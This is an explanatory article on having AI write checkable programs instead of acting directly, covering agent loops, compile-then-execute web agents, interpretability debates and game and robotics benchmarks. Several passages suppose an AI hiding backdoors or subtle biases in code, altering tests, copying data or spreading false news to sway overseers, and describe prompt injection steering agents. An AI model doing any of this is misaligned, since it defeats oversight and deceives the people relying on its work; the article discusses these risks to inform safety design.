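# AI that writes inspectable programs instead of acting directly, as a safety strategy

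## What is the difference between an AI that acts and an AI that builds a tool?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Other software can turn that text into actions, such as clicking on a web page, editing a file or making a payment. In most systems of this kind, the model picks an action, receives the result, and then picks the next action. A system that works this way is an acting agent. The alternative is to use the model earlier, to write an ordinary computer program for the job. People and other software check the program, and then it does the job without the model. This approach is of interest for safety because people can examine a program before it has done anything. How much safety it adds depends on what the model writes, when it writes it, and whether anyone checks it.

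### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the acting agent its standard form. The model receives an observation, writes some reasoning in plain language, takes an action and receives a new observation. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c_t* = (*o*_1, *a*_1, …, *o_t*), which is everything it has observed and done so far. It takes an action *a_t* according to a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. In an acting agent, the policy is the language model itself.

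The software around the model can be very simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. The loop gets the next tool request from the model, runs the tool, stores the output, and repeats until the model requests "finish". The model therefore determines the control flow (the order of the steps and the conditions for taking each one) during the task, so nobody can read it beforehand. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems like this and uses "workflow" for those that run models and tools along "predefined code paths".

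Imagine that an AI is asked to add the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. If it acts directly, it opens the shop's page, searches for headphones, opens several products, reads their reviews, and adds one to the cart. Before each action, the model reads whatever is on the page, including sellers' descriptions, advertisements, customers' reviews, and any prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted to steer the model.

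What an overseer sees depends on the product's settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for a browser agent built on the company's Claude models, lists three modes. In one, the agent pauses for approval before each action. In another, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In the last, nothing checks the actions. Purchases are off limits in every mode. Someone approving each action sees one click at a time, just before it happens, and can't tell from the click on the seventh product whether the model passed over a better one on the way. With automatic approval, a person can mostly review only what has already happened.

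The record is still useful because, as Yao and colleagues point out, people can read the model's written reasoning and edit it mid-task to correct the agent's course. But it covers only one run, and the agent may act differently in the next.

### The build stage and the run stage

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) uses the headphones example to argue that an AI should build a tool instead of acting directly. Several of the same researchers then built a working system called Baya. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The AI writes and tests a program in the build stage, and the program does the job in the run stage.

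During Baya's build stage, the model has the user's request and a catalogue of functions for operating the website, but no access to the website. It writes a Python program and tests that run the program against made-up replies: a success, a server error, and an empty list. During the run stage, a separate process with the user's login runs the program on the live site.

This only works if someone has already supplied functions with fixed meanings. A click at a given spot on the screen might open a product or submit an order, depending on the page. Chow and colleagues therefore wrote a contract for every function. The contract for `search_products` requires a non-empty query and guarantees a list of products with name, price, rating and stock status. It also guarantees that the search changes nothing on the site, and specifies what happens when nothing matches or the login fails. Unlike a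 request for "the best headphones under $200", this contract is a small specification, which is an exact statement of what a program must and must not do.

With such functions to hand, a program for the job could be as short as this:

```
found = search_products("noise cancelling headphones")
options = [p for p in found
           if p.in_stock and p.rating is not None and p.price < 200]
if options:
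    best = max(options, key=lambda p: p.rating)
    add_to_cart(best.sku)
else:
    print("Nothing suitable found")
```

An overseer can read the whole program before it sends the shop any requests. The program calls the site in two places, and only the call to `add_to_cart` changes anything. No line makes a payment, sends a message or opens the account settings, and a review on the site cannot add one later.

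A careful reader will also find choices to dispute in the program. It defines "best" as the highest average rating, so headphones with a single five-star review beat a pair with 4.8 stars from two thousand buyers. It leaves out unrated products, rejects a pair priced at exactly $200, and ignores delivery charges. An AI that acts directly has to make the same choices, perhaps differently on each run, but it leaves no code in which a reader can find and dispute them.

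Chow and colleagues asked an acting agent to report one customer's completed orders and total spending over four months. The agent filtered the orders by status and date but not by customer, and it returned another customer's figures without detecting the error. Baya's program for the same task included all three filters. If it had left out the customer filter, a person could have caught the mistake by reading the program before it ran.

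Someone who reads the headphones program still has to trust that `add_to_cart` does what its name suggests, so Piet and colleagues want people or analysis tools to validate such functions before any program uses them. The stages can also alternate. When a program fails on the live site, Baya passes a restricted error message back to the model, which may rewrite the program up to three times. One of the paper's examples is a wishlist function whose documentation lists the quantity as optional, although the site rejects requests without it. Each rewrite is a new build stage, so a person's approval of the original program does not cover the rewritten one.

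An AI cannot do every job by writing a program in advance. The steps for "Read my emails and complete all the action items in them," for example, depend on what the emails say, so nobody can write the program before reading them.

### The range in between

Many current products fall between an AI that acts in a loop and one that writes a fixed program. Several involve code or a plan but give an overseer little to check.

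| Arrangement | What picks each action during the task | What an overseer can read beforehand |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Acting agent | The model, after every result | At most the next action |
| Code that the model writes and runs at once | The model, several actions at a time | The current script, if anything pauses for a reader |
| Approved plan, then an acting agent | The model, within the plan | A description in ordinary language |
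| Script that launches acting agents | The script orders the steps; models pick the actions inside them | The order of the steps |
| Fixed program with bounded model calls | The program, using some values from a model | Every action the program can take |
| Fixed program with no model calls | The program | Every action, and the full rule for taking it |

It has become common for models to write code that runs immediately, a practice often called "code mode". *RubricRefine* (2026) defines the term as the model emitting executable code as its action. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives a typical example, in which someone wants to know which team members went over their travel budget. The model writes a short script that fetches the expenses of 20 people, more than 2,000 line items, adds them up and prints the two or three names over the limit.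 The script runs immediately in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and only the final output goes back to the model.

The scripts here are meant to reduce the use of tokens, the chunks of text by which providers meter a model's work. On complex research tasks, average use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. The model can then read a script's output and write another, so this is the agent loop with larger steps. *DADL* (2026), a proposal for describing business software to AI models, notes that a system could still inspect each snippet before it runs, but also that an injected prompt may add code that makes unexpected calls.

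So writing code is not enough by itself, and it may add a hazard. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* warns that running agent-written code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, overheads that direct tool calls avoid. It also describes agents saving working code as functions for later use. A saved function could become a fixed program if someone reviewed it and then ran it without the model.

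An AI that follows an approved plan is closer to one that builds a tool. In the older version of its side panel, Claude in Chrome proposes a plan that names the websites it will visit and the approach it will take, and after approval it acts independently within those limits. The list restricts which websites it can visit, but the steps are in ordinary language, and the model still decides how to carry them out based on the live page. In Piet and colleagues' view, text injected into the page can therefore still influence what the model does, even when the plan never changes.

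Scripts that launch agents are the easiest programs to mistake for this strategy. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) announced a feature in the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in which the model writes a JavaScript program that coordinates many agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a user can open the raw script before approving a run. In one sample script, a line launches an agent to list the files in a folder, and the next launches an agent for each file to look for missing security checks. The control flow is fixed and easy to read, but each step is carried out by an agent that acts directly with its own tools, and a reader can't tell from the script what those agents will do.

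The design in *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It starts from the task of fetching and summarising eight web pages. A loop written in code visits all eight, whereas a model in charge of the loop may fetch one twice, skip another or stop early. But the design also lets a program have the model choose the next stage, or run a loop in which the model picks every step up to some maximum. A reader can still list everything that might happen if each possible stage is fixed code, but not if the model can use tools freely inside a stage.

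A bounded model call gives a language model a narrower role. A fixed program calls the model to get one value in a set format, and the model cannot choose actions. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health insurer deciding whether to cover a GLP-1 drug, a class of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar measure called A1c, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments have failed. Ordinary code then approves patients who have the diagnosis, or who have a BMI of at least 30 and failed earlier treatments, and denies everyone else. If the model misreads the chart, the result can be a wrong approval, but the error cannot cause the chart to be emailed to a stranger.

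Trooskens and colleagues print the specification next to the program, and a reader comparing them can see within a minute that they don't quite match. The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100. The printed program has no such check, but it does have one on A1c, which the specification doesn't mention. The BMI check may be inside the extraction step, which the program calls by name. If it isn't, a BMI of 29.0 that the model misreads as 290 could get a patient approved.

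The strategy covers fixed programs with bounded model calls and fixed programs with none. A system qualifies if someone could list, before it runs, every action it might take. The strategy also includes checking the program, because a fixed program that nobody reads or tests offers only part of the protection.

### Fixed, deterministic and inspectable

A deterministic program gives the same output every time for the same input and state. When Trooskens and colleagues repeated identical inputs, their programs gave the same outputs 100% of the time, compared with 95% for direct calls to a language model at the setting meant to remove randomness. For programs that interact with the outside world, Piet and colleagues call only the program's own steps deterministic, because website replies and the results of model calls can still vary. For example, a program that picks headphones from a shop may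 choose one pair on Monday and another on Friday because the prices have changed, even though it follows the same rule.

A deterministic program can still be wrong. Of 400 programs that Trooskens and colleagues generated for a test of function calling, 16 ran without error but returned wrong values. These were found only by comparing their output with known answers. Without that check, they would have been deployed and made the same mistake every time they received the same inputs.

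It also doesn't make a program readable. The generated code had a cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through the code, of 23.8. Human code averages about 8, so a person checking the generated code has roughly three times as many routes to follow.

A neural network is also a fixed program. Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments with a "frozen" model, PaLM-540B, whose 540 billion numerical weights stayed the same while the agent acted. Those weights map observations to actions, just as a policy written in eight lines of Python does. A person can check the Python by reading it, but nobody can read through the weights and find out which headphones the model will choose, or what it will do when a review contains an instruction.

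A checked, fixed program offers protection in three separate ways. The program is written before it meets outside data, so nothing in that data can add an action to it. People can read the program, so they may find a mistake or an unwanted purpose before it does any harm. Code also has an exact meaning, so a machine can in some cases prove that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. A system need not use all three. Chow and colleagues base Baya's security on fixing the program in advance and mention inspection only as a further benefit.

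## Why might we trust the program without trusting the AI that wrote it?

A mathematician can accept a rival's proof without trusting the rival, because anyone with the training can check each step. AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argues that people could come to trust AI-written programs in much the same way, because a developer who can't understand a neural network might still understand a program that the network writes. He made the argument in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong.

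### From proofs to programs

A proof is easy to check, whoever found it. But a weak chess player can't confirm that a grandmaster's suggested move is the best one, and has to trust both the grandmaster's skill and wish to help. Skalse compares this to the difference between two classes of problems in the theory of computation. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes very long. EXP contains all of these, plus problems for which nobody knows a quick check.

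Many jobs people want AI to do resemble the chess move. Skalse mentions economic activity, engineering and politics, where an AI might make better decisions than people, but people would struggle to tell whether it had. Even where people could check every decision, checking them all would defeat the purpose of automation.

Anyone who can't check the answer has to trust the network that gave it. That means either examining the network or trusting the process that trained it. Skalse therefore counts three usual ways to trust an AI's answer:

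- Check the answer itself, and use AI only for problems where this is possible.
- Check the network, for example through interpretability (working out what a network computes internally) or red-teaming (trying to make it misbehave).
- Trust the training, by learning more about how networks learn or by improving the data and rewards.

In Skalse's fourth way, the network writes a readable program, which then gives the answer. Someone with good reason to trust the program can trust its chess moves without trusting the network or being able to judge any of the moves.

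Checking the program instead of its answers can also save a lot of work. Suppose checking one answer takes *c* hours, checking the program takes *r* hours, and the program will produce *n* answers. Checking every answer takes *nc* hours, so checking the program is quicker whenever *n* is greater than *r*/*c*. If nobody can check the answers, checking the program is the only option.

### What a reader could establish

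Suppose a network writes a chess program that lists the legal moves, looks several turns ahead, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best score. An amateur could understand the code and confirm that the program considers every legal move and has no instruction to lose to a particular opponent. They couldn't tell from the code how well the program plays, but they could find out by having it play a few thousand games against other programs.

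In Skalse's medical example, developers want a truthful, unbiased adviser that nobody can talk into recommending homeopathy. They could train a language model on people's ratings of its answers and then red-team it. They would then be reasonably sure of its behaviour, but not very sure, because they can't try every input and don't understand the network's internal numbers. The model could instead write an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from explicit rules. In the simplest version, the rules choose from a fixed list of treatments, so if the list contains no homeopathic remedies, no input can make the program recommend one.

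This guarantee is strong but narrow, because the same expert system could still recommend the wrong antibiotic. A reader can rule out homeopathy from the list of treatments alone, but needs medical knowledge and results from patients to confirm that the advice is good. Skalse was "pretty sure" that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could write a decent medical expert system with a little direction, but gave no example.

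### Is it easier to write a program than to understand a network?

It isn't obvious that readable programs can do the most valuable jobs. Skalse doesn't know whether one could do the work of a chief executive. But he argues that if full interpretability is possible, then readable programs exist for every important task, because a full explanation of a network that does the task would amount to a readable program. Somebody would still have to find these programs, and Skalse accepts that a model may be unable to write programs for everything it can do, just as people are.

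One commenter made the comparison with interpretability more precise by setting out two problems:

- **Explanation:** given a network that does a task, explain how the network works.
- **Replacement:** given the same network, produce a program that does the task about as well, and explain how the program works.

The replacement problem is at most as hard as the explanation problem, because anyone who can explain the original network can hand it back as the "program", together with the explanation. Replacement may well be easier, because the writer can choose a design that people can easily follow.

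Replacing a neural network with a program is at most as hard as explaining it, if a neural network counts as a program. But the strategy usually requires readable code, and a partial explanation of a network may not be enough to write any. For example, someone might learn that king safety affects a network's chess moves without learning enough to build a chess engine. Replacing the network with readable code is at most as hard as explaining it only if the explanation is full enough for someone to rebuild the network as code.

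The commenter also considers the two solutions equally useful, which is true if the new program replaces the network everywhere. But if the developer keeps using the network for other jobs, such as writing more programs, explaining the program doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

Researchers disagree about whether writing a replacement is easier in practice. Segerie and Bushnaq (2023) took opposite sides in a public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie compares the situation to a software engineer joining a company and finding a bug in code they barely understand, where rewriting that part from first principles may be easier than patching it. He also points to a well-known study of GPT-2, an early language model, in which researchers traced how the model chooses between "John" and "Mary" to continue a sentence. Their description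 was already huge, but it still didn't account for all of the model's performance on this one small task.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, thinks that reverse engineering the algorithms inside neural networks would probably be a lot easier than writing them from scratch. Networks often have more weights, or adjustable numbers, than they had training examples, yet they do well on new examples. Bushnaq takes this to imply that they run algorithms much simpler than their weights suggest, and that researchers have been looking at the wrong units. He compares studying single neurons to asking which transistor in a laptop is "the Safari transistor". He also argues that GPT-3, an early language model, must contain algorithms that nobody knows how to write, since engineers in 2005 could store facts in a database but couldn't write a program that could talk.

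That last point is a serious problem for human programmers starting from scratch, but less of one if AI programmers can discover the missing algorithms, as the strategy's most ambitious uses would require. On the other side, Bushnaq could name only one published case of reverse engineering that he was fairly confident was right, that of a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Neither man could point to a readable program with the abilities of a language model.

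Developers can also mix the two approaches. The commenter who compared the two problems suggests having language models write 1,000 Python functions that each detect one feature of a chess position, such as whether White has both bishops or whether three pawns protect White's king. A conventional search would look ahead, and a neural network would score positions using the features. If the features are useful, a smaller network should play equally well, though how much smaller is unknown. Interpretability researchers would then have less to explain.

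### Do rules break down on hard problems?

Another commenter doubted that readable programs could come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, and thought that writing such a program would probably take an AGI. Skalse agrees, but says that the proposal was meant to produce systems that people can trust without having to solve interpretability, not to avoid building AGI.

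The same commenter argues that intelligence may be too messy to write down, since every known example comes from brains and neural networks, which the comment calls "large blobs of optimized compute", and none from expert systems. Skalse concedes that a readable AGI would probably be much harder to build than an ordinary one, though it's unclear how much harder, and repeats that interpretability would also fail if intelligence can't be made readable. This defends the proposal against interpretability researchers, but not against developers who are happy to use a network they don't understand, because that network will still work if both approaches fail.

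A more practical objection is that expert systems break on unusual cases. One commenter expects a small neural network trained on examples from GPT-4 to be more robust than a set of rules at tasks such as paraphrasing a text or judging whether its tone is positive. Such tasks have many exceptions, and the rules for handling them can interact in unexpected ways. A readable program would help people understand a failure, but only after it had happened.

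Skalse had no counterexample, but replied that expert systems failed mainly because they took so much work to build. IBM's question-answering system Watson, for example, took a large team of experts four years. A fleet of AI programmers might do 1,000 years' worth of work in a weekend. That much labour would certainly help, but it wouldn't ensure that the rules fit together, and the resulting program could take a very long time to read.

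Even a well-made program may contain rules that nobody can justify. A strong chess engine might favour an odd-looking feature of a position because it tends to go with winning. Skalse doesn't mind this if people can understand the rule itself. "Start from the end" is understandable advice for solving a maze, even without a theory of why it works. Anyone who keeps asking "why?" eventually runs out of answers. The commenter who raised the issue suggested that safety might only require people to understand a rule well enough to see that it does nothing dangerous.

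That standard is helpful, though how helpful depends on what the program controls. A thousand unexplained rules in a chess engine can affect only the choice of move. In a program that approves loans, they could add up to discrimination that isn't visible in any single rule.

### Building an AI system by reviewed changes

In 2024, Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, both of the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, proposed "constructability", a way to build complete AI systems out of readable code. It is modelled on the pull request, the standard process in which a programmer submits a change to shared code and others review it before it goes in. A mistake leads to a specific edit that a person can read, rather than to small adjustments across a network's weights as in ordinary training.

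To improve a program that plays the board game Go, an existing Go engine might find the move that lost a game. A language model would then explain what a better move would have achieved, and another model would turn the explanation into code. Automatic tests, simulations and human reviewers would check the change. Segerie and Gédéon would start with hybrid systems, in which small neural networks do narrow jobs that are hard to write as code, and would replace those networks with code where possible.

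Proponents' best evidence that this approach could work is Stockfish, a chess engine that improved for years through tested pull requests. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the newer version should take about 99% of the points against the older one. The code stayed at around 14,000 lines, so a system can become superhuman without becoming enormous. But chess is unusually well suited to this method, because developers can test any change by playing thousands of games and counting the wins. Even in chess, the best results came from combining ordinary code with a neural network, which Stockfish's developers added in 2020.

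For more general abilities, Segerie and Gédéon offer a rough calculation. A person who learned one concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that comes to 100 million lines, about their estimate for Apple's macOS. The calculation assumes that people's concepts can be written in ten lines each, which is close to the point in dispute. Segerie and Gédéon say that the plan depends on whether systems made of separate, explainable parts can match large neural networks, and that they don't know the answer.

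They built a small prototype to recognise a type of flower, mostly daisies, in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Their program treats a flower head as a central disk with petals. An existing tool cut the photographs into segments. One small network learned to recognise petals, another learned to recognise disks, and a third combined the two to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy. The complete system correctly judged whether a photograph showed the flower 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of similar size. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half of the photographs showed the flower.

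The readable design made three times as many mistakes, 24 per 100 photographs instead of 8. The prototype also tested only part of the proposal. Its components were still neural networks, so a reader could follow how the program combined petals and disks but not how it recognised either. Segerie and Gédéon had wanted AI models to sort the image segments, but the models were too unreliable, so people sorted them by hand. The result is weak evidence about what current AI models could build, because the prototype was a quick first attempt with 2024 models and covered only one type of flower.

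Segerie and Gédéon describe their proposal as "armchair reasoning" and consider their case for its safety weaker than their case for its feasibility. The plan needs an international agreement to keep powerful AIs inside laboratories, and they call such restraint by AI companies "very unstable". Their working hypothesis is that they can neglect the most deeply hidden forms of deception, which is a large assumption for a strategy that is most attractive when the AI writing the code might be deceptive.

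### How much can an AI write down?

People know how to do many things that they can't program, such as recognising a friend's face. If the same is true of AI models, readable programs will always be less capable than the models that write them. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that this problem will shrink. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He expects that fraction to keep growing with intelligence, so that an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at turning its knowledge into code. Developers would then use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms, and deploy only the resulting code, with proofs that it does what they asked. If a brilliant scientist found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, we would ask for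 the code and check it instead of putting the scientist at the controls.

Cats and people are only two data points, which is weak evidence of a trend. Even if Tegmark is right, programs could fall further behind the models that write them. If a model has an amount of knowledge *K* and can export a fraction *f* of it, the knowledge left behind is (1 − *f*)*K*. A model with 100 units of knowledge that can export half leaves 50 behind. If its successor has 300 units and can export 70%, it leaves 90 behind. The exported program has improved from 50 units to 210, but the advantage of using the model directly has grown too.

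How much this matters depends on the job. A program that does a job well enough can be worth using even if a model could do it better. For jobs that no program can do, a larger exportable fraction elsewhere doesn't help. In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (2025), Luca Rivelli of the University of Padua proposes that advanced AIs should design deterministic algorithms for critical systems and people should decide whether to use them. He notes that surgeons, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators already follow fixed procedures because human judgement is unreliable, so it would be odd to give the same work to language models, which are also unreliable. But he expects some jobs to remain beyond programs, because climate change, the world economy and large social systems may be too complex for fixed rules, or may need rules too complex for anyone to understand.

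The company Conjecture aims for a compromise it calls "cognitive software", which uses ordinary code wherever possible and neural networks only for small jobs within it. Unlike Skalse's proposal, this keeps models in the run stage, so people still have to trust them for whatever the code can't check. Conjecture also stresses that readable code makes it easier to hold people responsible. If a social network's code contained a line that made posts by an ethnic minority 10% less popular, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, whereas the social media company could blame the algorithm if a neural network had learned to do the same thing.

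Conjecture acknowledges that some code is unreadable. It retells a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database software, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings. Nobody understands the whole program, so after each change the programmers run millions of tests and fix whatever broke. An AI-written program this hard to understand would lose most of its advantage over a neural network.

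### Lying in one answer and lying in a program

So far, the main worry has been that the AI might be unable to write a good program, but it might also be unwilling to. An AI with its own aims could deliberately give people bad advice, and asking it for a program makes this harder in some ways.

Suppose a government asks an AI which of two companies should run its power grid, and the AI secretly prefers one of them. If it answers directly, it can tailor its reasons to that one decision. If the government instead asks for a program that scores any bid for any public contract, the AI has to commit to a scoring method before it knows which bids it will be used on. The AI could still add a special case that favours one company, but someone reading the code could find it, and it would look as suspicious as separate circuitry for 237 + 418 in a calculator.

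A general program also gives people more to test. They can run it on old contracts whose outcomes they know, or ask other AIs for programs that do the same job and look into any cases where the results differ. None of this is possible with a single answer to a new question.

But the AI could favour an option without writing an obvious special case. It could give slightly too much weight to some quality that the option happens to have, and the rule might look reasonable. It could also guess how people will use the program, especially if the request is narrow. Skalse accepts that developers must at least be able to get code without backdoors they can't detect, so in practice the AI that writes it needs to be "reasonably aligned". Trust in the program therefore depends crucially on whether readers can find flaws that a capable AI has hidden, which experiments need to test.

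### The AI is still an agent while it writes

One commenter asked Skalse how this approach makes anyone safer if people need a powerful, unreadable AI to write the program, since they would have to know that AI was safe before using it. Skalse replied that, in theory, they wouldn't have to, because they could check its output. He also expects an AI that writes programs to be easier to make safe than one that runs things by itself, because writing a program is a limited task with an end, and an AI can do it without lasting goals in the outside world.

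Trusting the program without trusting the AI works well when the model only receives a request and returns a file of code. Modern coding systems also read documentation, install software, run tests and revise their work for hours. They act directly while they build the program, and checking the finished program won't reveal everything they did. A system could have copied data, altered the tests or attacked another computer and still delivered a flawless program.

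People can limit what the AI that writes the program is able to do. Rivelli would train it mainly on science and engineering, have experts direct and review its work, and leave every decision about deployment to people. He admits that no such scheme can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced and deceptive AI, and that such an AI might use false news to influence the people making those decisions. Segerie and Gédéon would keep the AI in a closed environment under constant checks. Baya's build stage, which is cut off from the live website, is a modest working example of a closed environment.

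An AI that writes a program is easier to confine than one that does the job itself. An AI that manages a bank account has to be able to move money, while one that writes a program to manage the account can work with invented balances and no network connection. The AI is less isolated if it needs real data or live systems to get the program right, or if it repairs the program after every failure. Developers who rely on this strategy therefore have to secure the environment where the AI works as well as check the code it writes.

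## How well do AI-written programs perform in games and physical control?

Games and simulated robots are good places to measure how much performance people give up when they run an AI-written program instead of letting an AI act, because performance can be scored and mistakes do no harm. Researchers can run a program thousands of times and compare it with a language model that chooses every move, or with a neural network that has practised the same task. Several groups made these comparisons in 2026. The programs often matched or beat the models and networks, and they needed much less practice than the networks. They did worse at controlling the exact forces in a robot's joints. One group left two-player games out of its test of complete programs because good play usually requires searching ahead during the game.

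### Readable policies before language models

Before language models could write useful code, researchers extracted readable programs from trained networks. A network usually learns a game through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to score higher. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Abhinav Verma and colleagues, added a second step, a search for a program that behaves like the trained network. One test used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. According to *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, a driver in TORCS has up to 89 sensor readings and sets five controls: accelerator, brake, clutch, gear and steering.

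The search worked by imitation, using a method that *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) identifies as DAgger. The program drove, the network supplied the action it would have taken in each situation the program reached, and the program learned from the growing collection of corrections. The program could use only a small language made for the task, with instructions such as `peek`, which reads a sensor. Someone had to design that language, and the network had to learn to drive before the program could imitate it. Also in 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests, from trained networks.

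Language models made it possible to produce control programs without first training a neural network for the task. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues used a model to turn plain-language instructions into Python code for a robot. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes these programs as combinations of perception calls, ready-made movements and control flow. CaP-X, a later benchmark, tested 12 leading models on this kind of work and found that their success fell sharply without the ready-made functions that people had designed.

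### Propose, run, revise

Liang and colleagues' robot programs came from a command. Today's method adds practice. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, use a simple version for Atari video games:

1. **Propose.** The model receives a description *c* of what the program can observe and which actions it can take, and writes a first program, π_1.
2. **Run.** The program plays one episode, which is a single game from start to finish. This produces a record τ_*i* of everything that happened and a score *r_i*.
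3. **Revise.** The model reads the current program, the record and the score, and writes the next program: π_(*i*+1) = LLM(*c*, π_*i*, τ_*i*, *r_i*).
4. **Keep the best.** After 20 episodes, the program with the highest score becomes the final one.

Steps 1 to 4 are the build stage. In the run stage, the final program plays without the model.

Pong shows how a revision can help. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. One of the model's programs aimed the paddle at the ball's current height and held still whenever it was within 8 pixels. It lost by 8 points, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model then changed the target to something like this:

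```
target_y = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
```

Here `ball.dy` is the distance the ball moves vertically in one step, so the paddle heads for where the ball should be five steps later. The model also cut the margin from 8 pixels to 4. In the next game, the program won by 18 points.

Revisions often lower the score. Of 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best program already found in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the previous episode. The best program typically appeared around the fifth of 20 attempts. No program crashed or returned an invalid action, so the lower scores came from the model sometimes replacing a good rule with a worse one. Without the fourth step, users would often get one of the worse programs.

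Keeping the best result can overstate how well a program performs, because it may have had a lucky game. Ahmed and colleagues report the best episode of each run, so their results may be inflated. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*, were stricter and chose only among programs that had completed 100 episodes. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*. They froze 980 programs and ran each on 100 problems that the AI hadn't seen while writing it.

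*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) searches by keeping a tree of programs instead of always revising the latest one. It chooses which to revise next with Thompson sampling, a method that usually picks a promising candidate but sometimes tries a less-tested one. A program that makes an illegal move gets a value of 0. Any other program gets 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is its reward in the game, from 0 to 1, so a program that follows the rules always scores higher than one that breaks them. The search took 89 rounds on average, with a limit of 256.

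### Compared with a model that chooses every move

Lou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of Google's smaller models, write programs to play 16 one-player text games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and 2048. The programs received a mean reward of 0.870, compared with 0.673 when the same model chose each move itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, received 0.844 when it chose each move.

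The lead over GPT-5.2 is thin. The programs won three games, lost five and tied eight, and every tie was a perfect score on both sides. These are the other eight:

| Game | AI-written program | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
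| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2 would have been ahead by 0.872 to 0.861. In that game, 22% of its moves were illegal, while the program made none. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times to save money, against 20 for the programs, so the small differences in Blackjack and Sokoban mean little. The programs had practice on each game, and GPT-5.2 didn't. A program from a weak model therefore seems to have roughly equalled a much stronger model that was playing unprepared.

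Running the programs cost almost nothing, while playing the games with GPT-5.2, at the high setting and with reasoning turned off, cost about $640.

In their Atari tests, Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, either write a program to play the game or choose each action itself. The programs scored higher in all six games. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the program scored +18 and the model scored −17. A larger model might play Pong better than Haiku did, but it would be unlikely to match the program's speed. The program took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, while the model took 1.29 seconds, about 113,000 times as long. This delay matters more in robotics, because an Atari simulator can be paused while the model chooses an action but a falling robot can't.

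Writing a program also took far fewer tokens than playing directly. In Flappy Bird, a game about steering a bird through gaps between pipes, the model used 96,000 tokens to write a program that kept the bird flying for all 20,000 steps of the test. When the model played the game itself, it used 44.5 million tokens and got through five pipes.

In games like these, someone who chose the program for safety reasons would lose little or no performance and save a lot of time and money. But these games suit programs well because they have fixed rules, a clear score and a small set of actions, and a player can often do well by applying the same few calculations at every step.

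### Compared with trained networks

A network trained on a task, often for millions of steps, is harder to beat than a language model attempting it unprepared. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested programs against the best of several reinforcement learning methods in 19 environments. Their method, PromptPO, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of the observations, actions and reward, but not of how actions change the environment. The model writes ten programs per round and is then told how the best one performed.

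PromptPO equalled or beat the trained networks in 15 of the 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much practice as the networks. The environments included three simulations of real problems: giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and controlling self-driving cars as they merge onto a highway. The programs outscored the networks on insulin and traffic, given the amount of practice the researchers allowed. For the pandemic, they needed less than a sixtieth as much practice.

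The programs and the networks both failed on two of the 15 tasks. These were grid mazes in which a player had to visit two special squares before the goal, and neither approach found this rule. When the researchers explained the squares in plain English, the model wrote a program that visited them. A hint like that would be much harder to give to a reinforcement learning algorithm.

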